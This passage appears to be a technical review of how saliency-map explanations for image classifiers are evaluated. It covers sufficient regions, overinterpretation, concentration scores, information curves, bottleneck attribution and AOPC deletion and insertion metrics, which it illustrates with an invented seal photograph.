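Checking that a region is minimal is also harder without monotonicity. For a monotonic classifier, it is enough to check that removing any single pixel from the region changes the class, but a non-monotonic classifier might return to the original class when several pixels are removed. Some recent methods still assume monotonicity, including *MiSS* (2026), which searches for minimal sufficient parts of three-dimensional point clouds.

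A picture of a washbasin shows a related problem with confidence scores. ResNet50 classifies the whole picture correctly with a confidence of 0.60. A very small region is sufficient for that class, but with a confidence of only 0.04. The δ-complete explanation reaches 0.757, and hiding it changes the class to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence down to 0.60, Kelly and Chockler had to add pixels until the region covered 82% of the image. The added pixels are also classified as "washbasin" on their own, but they lower the confidence when combined with the δ-complete explanation. The 82% is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence the classifier needed, because much of the region was added to reduce its confidence.

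### How large the regions are

Finding these regions exactly is computationally intractable, so Kelly and Chockler approximate them with a program called ReX. It divides a picture into four parts, hides every combination of them, and records which combinations keep the class. It then subdivides the parts in those combinations and repeats the process from different random divisions, 20 times in these experiments. Finally, it ranks the pixels by their estimated responsibility for the class.

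To find a complete explanation, ReX adds pixels to a blank picture in ranked order and removes the same pixels from the original. It stops when the classifier assigns the original class to the first picture with the required confidence and no longer assigns it to the second. If the confidence for the first picture differs from that for the unaltered original, ReX adds more pixels until the two match to four decimal places.

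Kelly and Chockler tested ResNet50, the smaller MobileNet and the transformer-based Swin_t on about 4000 ImageNet pictures and on two other data sets, PASCAL VOC and ECSSD. On average across the models and data sets, a sufficient explanation, which is enough to get the class, took up about 4% of the picture. A 1-complete explanation, which also reproduces the classifier's confidence, took up about 53%.

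The 4% figure also depends on the search method. Kelly and Chockler repeated the experiment with rankings from two other explanation methods. With LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered pictures, the sufficient regions averaged 14%. With Grad-CAM, they averaged about 5% on ResNet50 but about 61% on Swin_t. The 1-complete regions hardly changed, at 54% for LIME and 59% for Grad-CAM. A large sufficient region can therefore result from a poor ranking, even when the classifier needs very little of the picture.

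The classifier's prediction after the region is hidden is also informative. ResNet50 classified one picture as a colobus monkey, and hiding the δ-complete explanation, around the muzzle, changed the class to "guenon", another monkey. The rest of the picture still contained plenty of evidence for a monkey, but not for a colobus. A destroying region can therefore be small because a similar class scores nearly as high, and it need not contain all the evidence for the object. In the photograph of seals, by contrast, hiding the destroying region removed nearly everything that looked like a seal.

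### Many sufficient regions in one picture

The seal reader has two equally good sufficient regions, and an explanation that shows only A hides that B would also have sufficed. Having several sufficient regions is common in practice. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for several minimal sufficient regions in each picture by combining patches from a coarse grid. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) applied the idea to regions that follow the contours of a picture. They required each region to keep at least 90% of the original score with everything else blurred, and they showed three different regions that did so for one photograph of a bee-eater.

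In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) measured how often an image has more than one region that suffices for the classifier's decision. Their program starts from ReX's ranking of the pixels and moves a circular "searchlight" over the image, revealing only the pixels under it. If the classifier doesn't give these pixels the original class, the program enlarges or moves the circle. If it does, the program removes the pixels that aren't needed.

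For ResNet50, the program found at least two non-overlapping sufficient regions in about 92% of 3923 ImageNet pictures. The most common number of regions was three. When Chockler and colleagues required each region to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, 48% of the pictures still had two or more. The search can miss regions, so both percentages are lower bounds.

In theory, an image can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient regions. Chockler and colleagues imagine a classifier that checks whether at least half the pixels are green. In a completely green image, any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient region. An image with 10 pixels would have 252 such regions, and one with $n$ pixels would have $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$, which they prove is the maximum for any classifier.

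The choice among these regions often depends on the search. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) search for a compact mask that preserves a chosen output of the network. Their search penalises large masks, so when a picture contains several objects of the same kind, it would probably select only one or a few, as the search in Dabkowski and Gal's photograph selected one seal. *What Pixels Are Enough?* also contrasts sufficiency with the sensitivity that gradient maps measure. A pixel can have a large gradient even when the same information appears elsewhere in the picture, so a large gradient doesn't show that the classifier needs that pixel.

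Different classifiers also have different sufficient regions. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 models on 1000 ImageNet pictures. The average region ranged from about 5% of the picture for the largest models to 25% for one of the older Inception networks. They also compared the best model from each of five families on pictures that all five classified correctly. The average overlap between two models ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical regions. Each picture probably has several sufficient regions, so some of this disagreement may come from which one ReX happened to find for each model.

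### Overinterpretation

Some sufficient regions make no sense to people. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) studied this with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. For each picture, the researchers repeatedly hid the pixel whose removal reduced the classifier's confidence least, until only the most important pixels remained. They replaced hidden pixels with the average colour of the data set.

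Three kinds of neural network remained at least 99% confident when shown only scattered pixels that covered on average less than 5% of the picture. Carter and colleagues then kept a selected 5% of the pixels in every test picture. A ResNet18 network they had trained on ordinary pictures classified 94.8% of these reduced pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full pictures. With a random 5% of the pixels, it did no better than guessing. All three kinds of network were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full pictures.

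Four people tried the same task on 100 of the pictures. With 5% of the pixels visible, they classified 19% correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and people usually classify about 94% of full pictures correctly. Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in a region with no meaningful content.

They found something similar on ImageNet, where the Inception v3 network needed on average only 9% of a picture to be 90% confident. The sufficient pixels were often near the borders. For a pizza they lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

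To test whether these pixels contain real information about the class or merely trigger a quirk of one network, Carter and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on only the selected 5% of each CIFAR-10 picture. The new ResNet18 networks classified 95.0% of the reduced test pictures correctly, almost as many as a network trained and tested on full pictures. The researchers conclude that the pixels contain valid statistical patterns that carry over from training to test pictures.

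This result has another possible explanation. The original network determined which pixels were kept, so their arrangement may reveal the class it predicted. A new network could learn to infer this prediction from the arrangement, and would then be about as accurate as the original, which is what happened. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted class to avoid leaking the true label when the prediction was wrong, but the prediction itself can still leak. Random pixels can't leak it, and networks trained on a random 5% of each picture still classified about 51% correctly. Sparse pixels therefore do contain real information about the class, though perhaps less than the main result suggests.

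### Explanation or fault?

A sufficient region that looks meaningless may still correctly explain a strange classifier. The classifier assigns the class when it is given only those pixels, and if they contain a pattern that predicts the class, using them is a reasonable way to be accurate on the benchmark. Carter and colleagues argue that a faithful method should show such pixels if the model relies on them.

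The region may also be evidence of a fault in the classifier. Some sky alone does not justify 90% confidence that a picture shows a traffic light, and the sky may be a shortcut that fails on pictures from elsewhere. Carter and colleagues also hold this view, which is compatible with the other reading.

Both readings are wrong if they treat "sufficient" as meaning "used". Seal A is sufficient for the seal reader, but hiding it lowers the score for the whole photograph by only 0.05. Similarly, a few scattered pixels may be enough on a blank background but make little difference to the full picture. To show that the classifier depended on them in the full picture, one would have to remove them and see whether the class changed. A network's response to a picture that is 95% blank also depends on what fills the blank part.

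The size of a sufficient region is also inconclusive. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small regions may be a sign of overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training data, but they note that small regions may also show a strength, the ability to cope with heavily masked pictures. A good classifier should, for example, recognise a seal from its face alone.

The size of a sufficient region also isn't a consistent sign of misclassification. Carter and colleagues found that sufficient regions were smaller in misclassified pictures than in correctly classified ones, but Kelly and colleagues found that they were slightly larger. The studies used different data, networks and definitions of sufficiency, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

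A sufficient region can reveal a fault in a network without explaining its original decision. In one example, ResNet50 classifies a tennis photograph from Chockler and colleagues as "racket", and two of the sufficient regions contain parts of the racket. Another contains part of the player's shorts and has a slightly higher confidence, at 0.25 compared with about 0.23. The network may not have needed the shorts, since the racket was visible. But the fact that this region is sufficient suggests that the network could detect a racket where there is none, and someone could check this by running it on photographs of tennis players with empty hands.

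## Measures of how concentrated the evidence is

Finding a smallest sufficient region requires first choosing how confident the classifier has to be. Two saliency maps will usually select regions that differ in both size and the classifier's confidence, and a fixed confidence threshold can't always rank them. Dabkowski and Gal therefore combine size and confidence in a single number, the *concentration score*. Unlike overlap with an annotated box, this score requires running the classifier again.

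### How the score works

The calculation has five steps:

1. Apply a threshold to the saliency map to get the selected region.
2. Draw the tightest rectangle that contains the whole region. Its share of the image is $a$.
3. Cut out this rectangle and resize it to the size the classifier expects, ignoring its original proportions.
4. Run the classifier on the crop and read the probability $p$ of the class in question.
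5. Compute

$$s(a,p)=\log(\max(a,\,0.05))-\log(p)$$

Lower scores are better. A smaller crop lowers the first term, and a higher probability lowers the second. For the whole image the first term is zero, so the score is $-\log p$. With natural logarithms, the best possible score is about −3.00, for a crop of 5% or less that the classifier recognises with certainty. The score has no upper limit, because $-\log p$ goes to infinity as $p$ approaches zero.

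Dabkowski and Gal crop the image because a mask can change the classifier's answer by itself. They show a mask that alters a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly but stops the classifier from recognising the cat. Masks can also create evidence for a class. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) used a small picture of a bird for which a network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. They searched for a ranking of its pixels that would make the network answer "frog" when the top-ranked ones were pasted onto other, randomly chosen training pictures. They then tested the ranking by showing the network only the top-ranked pixels on a grey background. The probability of "frog", averaged over all numbers of visible pixels, rose to about 0.71. They note that the positions of the grey pixels can carry a signal. A rectangular crop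 has only four adjustable sides, which leaves little room for such a signal.

Cropping has side effects too. Resizing a crop that covers a tenth of the image magnifies it about threefold in each direction, and stretches it if its proportions differ from the image's. The classifier therefore receives a close-up, in which the object may be easier to recognise than in the original picture. GoogLeNet, the network in Dabkowski and Gal's main comparison, did slightly better on the central half of ImageNet pictures than on the whole pictures. The crop also includes any parts of the rectangle that the map marked as irrelevant.

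The floor of 0.05 prevents what Dabkowski and Gal call "instabilities at low area fractions". Without it, $\log a$ would fall towards minus infinity as the crop shrank, while $p$ would usually settle at some small positive value. A crop of a few pixels could then get an excellent score without showing anything recognisable. The floor also removes any reward for shrinking a crop below 5% of the picture. Explanations can be that small, since Kelly and Chockler's sufficient explanations took up about 4% on average, although the rectangles around them would be larger.

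### The score as a difference of surprisals

The *surprisal* of an event with probability $q$ is $-\log q$. It is zero for a certain event and grows as the event becomes less likely. Apart from the floor, the concentration score is the difference between two surprisals:

$$s=(-\log p)-(-\log a)$$

The first is the surprisal the classifier assigns to the class, given the crop. The second is the surprisal of a randomly chosen pixel falling inside the crop. For seal A and the seal reader, the values are 0.11 and 2.30, and the score is −2.20. Dabkowski and Gal interpret this difference as the relative amount of information between two indicator variables, or the "concentration of information" in the crop.

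The concentration score does not measure how much information the crop gives the classifier about the class, although its formula resembles an information measure. The usual measure for a single observation is pointwise mutual information, $\log p-\log p_0$, where $p_0$ is the probability of the class before the observation. If the seal reader's 0.10 serves as $p_0$, then A provides 2.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) of information about "seal", A with B provides 2.25, and the photographer's mark M provides none. A's concentration score is also 2.20, but this is a coincidence of the invented numbers. The concentration score uses the area in place of $p_0$, so M can get a better score merely because it is small.

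The score doesn't show that the evidence is concentrated in the crop either. The calculation doesn't use the rest of the photograph, so A scores −2.20 whether the photograph contains one seal or ten.

### Scoring the seals

Suppose that A, B and M each fill their own rectangle and that resizing doesn't affect the two invented classifiers. M covers 2% of the photograph, which counts as 5% because of the floor. The rectangle around both seals covers 60%.

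| Crop | Share after the floor | Seal reader | Mark reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.00 |
| A with B | 0.60 | −0.46 | 1.79 |
| M | 0.05 | −0.69 | −2.94 |
| Whole photograph | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the mark reader, M has by far the best score, although it ranks last on every measure of agreement with the annotated seals. For the seal reader, A comes first, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the least evidence that suffices. But M, which contains no evidence of a seal, comes second, ahead of the crop that contains all of it.

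This happens because the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the floored area to $p$, so halving the area exactly offsets halving the probability. The ratio is 0.05/0.10 = 0.50 for M and 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 for A with B. Any crop that covers 5% or less of the image and has a probability of 0.10 scores better than every crop that covers more than half the image, whatever probability the classifier assigns to the larger crop.

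The space between the seals also worsens the score of A with B. If the seals were side by side in a rectangle covering 20% of the photograph, A with B would score −1.56 and easily beat M. The seal reader would respond to the two seals the same way in both photographs.

With a thousand classes, an empty crop will rarely score so well. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) reports an average score of 4.72 on ImageNet for a mask that keeps nothing, compared with 0.44 for the whole picture. The problem is worse when there are few classes, as in many medical applications. If a two-class classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5 when it sees nothing useful, an uninformative crop of 5% scores −2.30, which is better than seal A's score. Requiring a minimum probability before comparing areas would avoid this,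 but it would bring back the fixed threshold that the score was meant to replace.

### From the GoogLeNet results to interpretability

Dabkowski and Gal calculated the average score for each of several kinds of box, using GoogLeNet on ImageNet. Excitation backprop, one of the methods they compared, traces the evidence for a class backwards through the network.

| Box | Average concentration score |
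|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.366 |
| Central rectangle covering half the image | 0.645 |
| From gradient maps | 0.451 |
| From excitation backprop | 0.415 |
| From their own masks | 0.318 |
| Annotated by people | 0.284 |

They cite the close match between the last two scores as support for the claim that their boxes are about as interpretable as the annotated ones. The gap of 0.034 is small, equivalent to a crop about 3% larger at the same probability. However, a smaller box with a lower probability can score the same as a larger box with a higher one, so similar averages don't show that the boxes are similar.

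They also don't show that people would understand the boxes equally well, because no people took part in the test. In the photograph Dabkowski and Gal used, a tight crop of the seal's face was sufficient and would probably score very well, although they thought a person would find it hard to recognise.

The central rectangle shows how much of the scale reflects area alone. It scores 0.72 better than the whole image, and 0.69 of this comes from halving the area, since the logarithm of one half is −0.69. A box chosen without using the picture or the classifier therefore gives two thirds of the improvement that the annotated boxes give over the whole image.

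The annotated boxes also had an advantage over the maps. When a picture had several annotated boxes, Dabkowski and Gal scored each one separately and averaged the scores, but a saliency map gets one rectangle around everything it selects. In the seal photograph, the annotation would score −2.20 for the seal reader, while a map that matched it perfectly would score −0.46.

Finally, the score depends on how good the classifier is, as Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge. The 1.366 for the whole image is GoogLeNet's average loss on the correct class. Phang and colleagues used ResNet-50, a more accurate network, and their 0.44 for the whole picture is slightly better than GoogLeNet's 0.451 with gradient maps. Their pictures came from the ImageNet training set, which may have made the network look better than it is. Even so, a good classifier with no explanation can outscore a weaker one with an explanation,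 so comparisons only make sense for the same classifier and pictures.

### Maps that ignore the picture

A fixed map can score better than a trained model's maps, even with the same classifier and pictures. In experiments by Phang and colleagues, a central rectangle covering half the picture scored −0.09, while the best score for a trained masking model was −0.03 (lower is better). The masking model was better at locating objects, with its boxes failing on 39.6% of pictures compared with 68.1% for the central rectangle.

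Gupta and colleagues found something similar with ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They gave every picture the same map, a blob that was strongest in the centre and faded outwards. It scored −0.97, better than Dabkowski and Gal's masks at −0.85. A map of random noise scored −0.35, the same as a map made by multiplying each pixel by its gradient.

Gupta and colleagues suspected that the blob did well because most of the objects were in the centre. To check, they replaced each picture with one of its corners, enlarged to full size, and the blob's score worsened to 0.46. But all five saliency methods scored −0.25 and random noise scored −0.24, so the score no longer distinguished the methods from one another and barely distinguished them from noise. They think this probably happened because they chose the thresholds from a coarse list. If so, better thresholds might restore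 the differences, but the ranking of methods would depend on a setting unrelated to the classifier.

### A dog's face or the whole dog

Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, object that the score penalises a map for marking a whole dog instead of just its face, because the face is enough to classify the picture. Similarly, for the seal reader, A alone scores better than A with B.

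This preference is a fault if the user wants to cut out the dog or see everything that contributed to the decision. If only the face is marked, they might expect the classifier to fail when the face is hidden, although the body might also be enough. The preference is correct if the user wants to know how little of the image the classifier needs. The face crop can even be more useful to an auditor, because a confident "dog" from the face alone shows that the classifier can recognise a dog without the lawn behind it.

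Mokuwe and colleagues instead propose one of the agreement scores, the share of saliency inside the annotated box. This removes the penalty for marking the whole dog but doesn't reward doing so, since maps of the face and of the whole dog both get a perfect 1. It is also computed without running the classifier, so it loses the main advantage of the concentration score.

### Thresholds and current use

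Researchers still use the score to compare new methods. For example, *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) uses it as a proxy for explanation quality when testing LILI, a variant of LIME. LIME weights *superpixels*, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels, by hiding random combinations of them. LILI fills the hidden superpixels with generated content instead of a flat colour.

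For each map, Lindl and colleagues score the crops produced by 20 evenly spaced thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the highest superpixel weight, and keep the lowest score. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the best version of LILI had an average score of −1.816, compared with −1.625 for standard LIME. This is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. The difference is small compared with the variation between pictures, as the middle half of LIME's scores spans 1.12. It also depends on how many pixels the method adds around each hidden area. With 3 extra pixels, LILI beat an older inpainting version of LIME, but with 8 the older version was better.

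Keeping the best of 20 crops avoids an arbitrary threshold, but the result then describes only one crop, not the whole map. One example is the invented map whose highest values are 0.9 on A and 0.6 on B. For the seal reader, thresholds of at least 70% of the maximum select only A, and the map scores −2.20. A map that marked only A would get the same score, as would one that gave M a value of 0.6.

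Other studies choose the region differently. Phang and colleagues keep everything above the map's average value and draw the rectangle around the largest connected piece. For a map that marks both seals, this rule would select only one of them and improve the seal reader's score from −0.46 to −2.20. The score also depends on which class is used. Lindl and colleagues use the class the network predicted, whereas Dabkowski and Gal use the correct label even when the network gives it a low probability. LILI's −1.816 therefore can't be compared with the 0.318 for Dabkowski and Gal's masks.

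Lindl and colleagues conclude from the scores that LILI gives "faithful and robust explanations". The scores show that the network recognises the selected crops, but not that it relied on them in the full picture. For robustness, they also repeated each explanation ten times and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed. LILI scored 0.852, slightly below standard LIME's 0.889.

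### Information curves

The concentration score is based on a single crop, with a penalty for the crop's area. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) use a series of pictures instead. They start with a completely blurred picture and sharpen more and more of it, beginning with the areas the saliency map ranks highest. At each stage they run the classifier and estimate how much information the partly sharpened picture contains, rather than measure its sharpened area.

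The estimate of a picture's information is its size as a losslessly compressed file, divided by the compressed size of the original. Smooth or blurred areas need fewer bytes than detailed ones because compression exploits regularity. The *accuracy information curve* shows the share of pictures that the classifier gets right at each level of information. The *softmax information curve* shows the probability of the original class at each level, divided by its probability for the original picture. The area under either curve is the map's score, and higher is better.

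Kapishnikov and colleagues give two reasons for not using area. A viewer can learn more from a few pixels along the edges of a cat than from the same number in its fur. They also argue that measuring area unfairly penalises methods that mark connected regions, because the same number of scattered pixels can span much more of the picture.

The curves are also useful when a picture contains several pieces of evidence. In a picture of a husky in front of snow, the husky may be enough for a correct answer, but a developer would also want to know that the snow comes second. A single sufficient region would not show this. The curves also handle scattered evidence better than a rectangle does, because they don't penalize the distance between regions. In one picture from the XRAI paper, the saliency method first selects one goldfinch, covering 3% of the picture, and then a second, for a total of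 10%.

On ResNet-50, the areas under the softmax curve were 0.760 for Grad-CAM, 0.749 for XRAI and 0.521 for plain gradients. A random ranking scored 0.445, and gradients multiplied by pixel values scored below random, at 0.315. On the Inception network, XRAI scored higher than Grad-CAM, at 0.720 against 0.703. The measure clearly separates the best methods from random rankings, but it doesn't show which of the top two is better, because their order differs between the two networks.

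File size is also an imperfect measure of the information a classifier uses, because it depends on the picture and the compression program, not on what the classifier has learned. Rippled water may need more bytes than a smooth seal, even for a classifier that relies only on the seal. A map that wrongly marked the water would then be penalized more than one that marked an equally irrelevant patch of clear sky.

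Kapishnikov and colleagues support the curves by reporting that the resulting rankings match visual impressions and are similar to those from tests of how well maps locate objects. They suggest using the curves in place of such tests when a data set has no object outlines. But this agreement supports the curves only if the classifier uses the objects themselves.

### Measuring information inside the network

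Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, measure information in the network itself. Their method is called *information bottleneck attribution*. It adds noise at one layer of a trained network and looks for the places where the network can tolerate the noise. The layer's output, $R$, still records roughly where in the picture each feature occurred. The method replaces it with

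$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with the same mean and variance as $R$. Each position and feature has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$ the original value passes through unchanged, and at $\lambda=0$ only noise gets through.

For each picture, a search adjusts all the values of $\lambda$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$$

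$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the classification loss, which rises if the noise destroys evidence for the class. $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the amount of information passing through the layer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search penalizes it. A value therefore passes through only if it helps the classification enough. Adding up the information at each position gives a saliency map in bits.

A single feature shows how the measurement works. If its value lies $r$ standard deviations from its mean, the information it contributes, in nats, is

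$$-\ln(1-\lambda)+\tfrac12\left[(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2r^2-1\right]$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the noisy value and pure noise. It is zero when $\lambda=0$. At $\lambda=0.5$, an average value ($r=0$) contributes 0.46 bits, and an unusual one ($r=2$) contributes 1.18. The sum over all features overestimates the true information because it treats the features as independent.

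In one example, the method assigned up to 3 bits per pixel to the faces of some monkeys and almost none to a tree. Because the method never underestimates the information, a region with zero bits is not necessary for the classification. Schulz and colleagues add that the network might still use such a region when there is no noise.

They also warn that the method may discard some of the evidence when a picture shows several objects of the same kind. For the seal reader, the search could replace seal B with noise and barely lower the probability. B would then get close to zero bits, which correctly indicates that the classifier doesn't need B while A is visible. But the classifier may still use B in the original photograph, and may still recognize a seal if A is hidden.

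The number of bits depends on $\beta$ and on the layer that receives the noise, although Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing regions, pictures and models. With a very large $\beta$, the search discards everything and the probability of the correct class falls to zero. Because the choice of layer also matters, comparing two networks in bits requires deciding which of their layers correspond.

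Even with this unit, other proxy measures are still needed. Schulz and colleagues tested their maps by comparing them with annotated boxes and by removing parts of the picture to see how the classifier responded. In the box test on ResNet-50, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the box contained. With their best setting, 62% of these pixels were inside the box, compared with 47% for the best existing method.

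### Complexity of the map

Samek and colleagues also use entropy and compressed file size, but apply them to the heatmap instead of the picture. They argue that a good heatmap should be sparse and not random, highlighting only the relevant parts. A noisy heatmap is hard to compress, so a small file suggests low complexity.

On ImageNet pictures, heatmaps saved as PNG files averaged 154 KB for relevance propagation, 164 KB for deconvolution and 177 KB for gradient maps. The order was the same for two other collections of pictures and for JPEG files. It also matched the order in which Samek and colleagues ranked the methods by removing regions from the pictures. With only three methods, however, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six.

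This measure doesn't use the classifier score, so a simple map can do well even if it is wrong. A single dot on M compresses to a very small file, whether it explains the mark reader correctly or the seal reader incorrectly. So would the central blob that Gupta and colleagues tested, which is the same for every picture. Grad-CAM has an advantage because it enlarges a coarse grid into a smooth map, which compresses well. Samek and colleagues call complexity an auxiliary criterion. It is most useful for choosing between maps that describe the classifier equally well, when the simpler one is easier to read.

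## Region perturbation: removing or restoring the image in ranked order

The main measure that Samek and colleagues propose is *region perturbation*, which removes the image piece by piece, starting with the regions that the saliency map ranks highest, and reruns the classifier after each removal. If the classifier relies on those regions, its score should fall early. The procedure needs no annotations or threshold, and variants of it are now standard in comparisons of saliency methods.

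### The procedure

1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by their saliency values.
2. Record the classifier score for the original image.
3. Replace the pixels of the highest-ranked region with something uninformative and record the new score.
4. Do the same to the next region, leaving the earlier replacements in place, until $L$ regions are gone.
5. Subtract each recorded score from the original score and average the differences.

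For one image, the result is

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

where $f$ is the classifier score, $x^{(0)}$ is the original image and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements. AOPC stands for *area over the perturbation curve*. On a graph of the score against the number of regions removed, it is the average gap between the starting score and the curve, so higher is better. Samek and colleagues then average it over all the images in a data set.

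### The 2015 experiment

Samek and colleagues used squares of 9 by 9 pixels as regions, each covering 0.157% of the image. They replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares with uniform random noise, which removed 15.7% of the image, and repeated this 10 times to reduce the effect of chance. They chose random noise because they count a region as highly relevant only if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They tested 5,040 images from ImageNet and 5,040 from each of two scene collections, SUN397 and MIT Places. One network classified the ImageNet images, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified the images from both scene collections.

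Relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution, which traces the network's output back to the pixels while discarding negative evidence, came second, and gradient maps came last. On SUN397, gradient maps did worse than a random order.

Samek and colleagues attribute this partly to a mismatch: gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, while the test replaces whole regions with noise. That doesn't explain why the same network's gradient maps beat a random order on MIT Places, at least over the first removals, but not on SUN397. Samek and colleagues suggest that SUN397 pictures are unlike those the network was trained on, so its gradients describe a score that training never made reliable for such pictures. They think the other two methods suffer less because those methods capture larger-scale features. This is plausible, but the two collections may differ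 in other ways.

The methods also beat the random order by much less on both scene collections than on ImageNet. A cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so removing random squares lowers the class score too. The lead can therefore be small even when the maps are good.

The number of steps also affects which method scores best. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the curve for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty image to the real one, fell by far the fastest at first but then levelled off. Averaging over only a few steps would therefore favour this method. Samek and colleagues stopped at 15.7% of the image, but the seals in the invented photograph cover 20%, so even a perfect ranking would leave part of a seal visible.

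### Deletion, insertion and the reverse order

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two related measures along with its masking method. The *deletion curve* plots the probability of the predicted class as pixels change to a constant value in ranked order, until none of the original image is left. The deletion score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. If deletion and AOPC use the same steps and replacement value, the average height of the curve equals the original probability minus AOPC, so both measures rank maps of the same image identically.

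The *insertion curve* shows how the probability changes as the original pixels replace those in a heavily blurred copy of the image, again beginning with the highest-ranked ones. The probability should rise early if the map is good, so a larger area under the curve is better. In the original experiment, Petsiuk and colleagues tested two networks with ImageNet pictures. On both networks, deletion and insertion ranked RISE first, followed by LIME, Grad-CAM and a sliding window that hides one square at a time.

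One can also remove the least relevant regions first, in which case the score should stay high for as long as possible. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) compared this order with the usual one and a random one, and found that the score fell fastest when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepFaith* that removing the least relevant regions first is equivalent to insertion if both use the same replacement value. Restoring the top $k$ of $L$ regions to an empty image produces the same picture as removing the bottom $L-k$ from the full image, so the two procedures trace the same curve in opposite directions. The match is only approximate for the curves in RISE, because Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted regions with a constant value but insert regions onto a blurred image.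 *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that changing the replacement value also changes how more than 15 methods rank on the deletion score.

### Scoring the seals

Suppose a map ranks seal A, seal B and the photographer's mark M, in that order, and the water stays in place. The seal reader gives the whole photograph a score of 0.95. Removing A lowers the score to 0.90, then removing B lowers it to 0.10, and then removing M changes nothing. The falls from the original score after zero, one, two and three removals are 0, 0.05, 0.85 and 0.85, and their average is 0.4375.

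| Order | Scores during removal | AOPC | Scores during restoration | Mean insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, M | 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.4375 | 0.10, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.7250 |
| A, M, B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.2375 | 0.10, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.7125 |
| M, A, B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.2250 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.5125 |

Both measures score the order A, B, M highest and M, A, B lowest. They differ on A, M, B, which ranks the irrelevant mark above the second seal. AOPC scores this order far below the best and barely above the worst, while insertion scores it almost as high as the best.

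The reason is that the two seals are redundant evidence. During removal, the score collapses only once the whole destroying region, A with B, is gone, so a map must rank both seals highly for an early collapse. During restoration, the score jumps as soon as one sufficient region appears. Once A is back, B can add only 0.05, so whether B comes second or third matters little. A map therefore has to rank all the redundant evidence highly to do well on deletion, but only one sufficient piece of it to do well on insertion.

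The two measures switch roles when evidence works only in combination. If a classifier gave 0.95 when both seals were visible and 0.10 otherwise, removing A alone would lower the score to 0.10. The orders A, B, M and A, M, B would then tie on AOPC at 0.6375, but their insertion scores would be 0.525 and 0.3125. The mark reader relies on a single indivisible piece of evidence, so both measures depend only on how early M appears and always rank the orders the same way.

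Some studies subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number. For the seal reader, the difference is 0.2125 for the order A, B, M, zero for A, M, B and −0.2125 for M, A, B. The zero for A, M, B no longer shows that the map ranks a sufficient region first but the redundant one last.

### Comparing different classifiers

The best possible AOPC depends on the classifier. In the seal photograph it is 0.4375 for the seal reader and 0.6375 for the mark reader, although the best order describes each classifier equally well. The seal reader's maximum is lower because it can still use a second seal after the first is removed.

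Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC* that the best possible AOPC depends on the model. They use two small models, each with four yes-or-no features. One adds 0.7 if either of the first two features is present and 0.3 if either of the last two is. Its best possible AOPC is 0.6. The other adds the same amounts only if both features of a pair are present, and its best is 0.925. (Their version of AOPC leaves out the zero at the start.) The best score can also differ between models without redundant features. For two models that add up weighted features, the correct ranking scores 0.75 and 0.90, with the lower score for the model that spreads its weight over more features.

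Edin and colleagues also found that the highest achievable AOPC differs greatly between real text classifiers. On the same data, it averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared AOPC across models, and warn that those studies' conclusions may be wrong.

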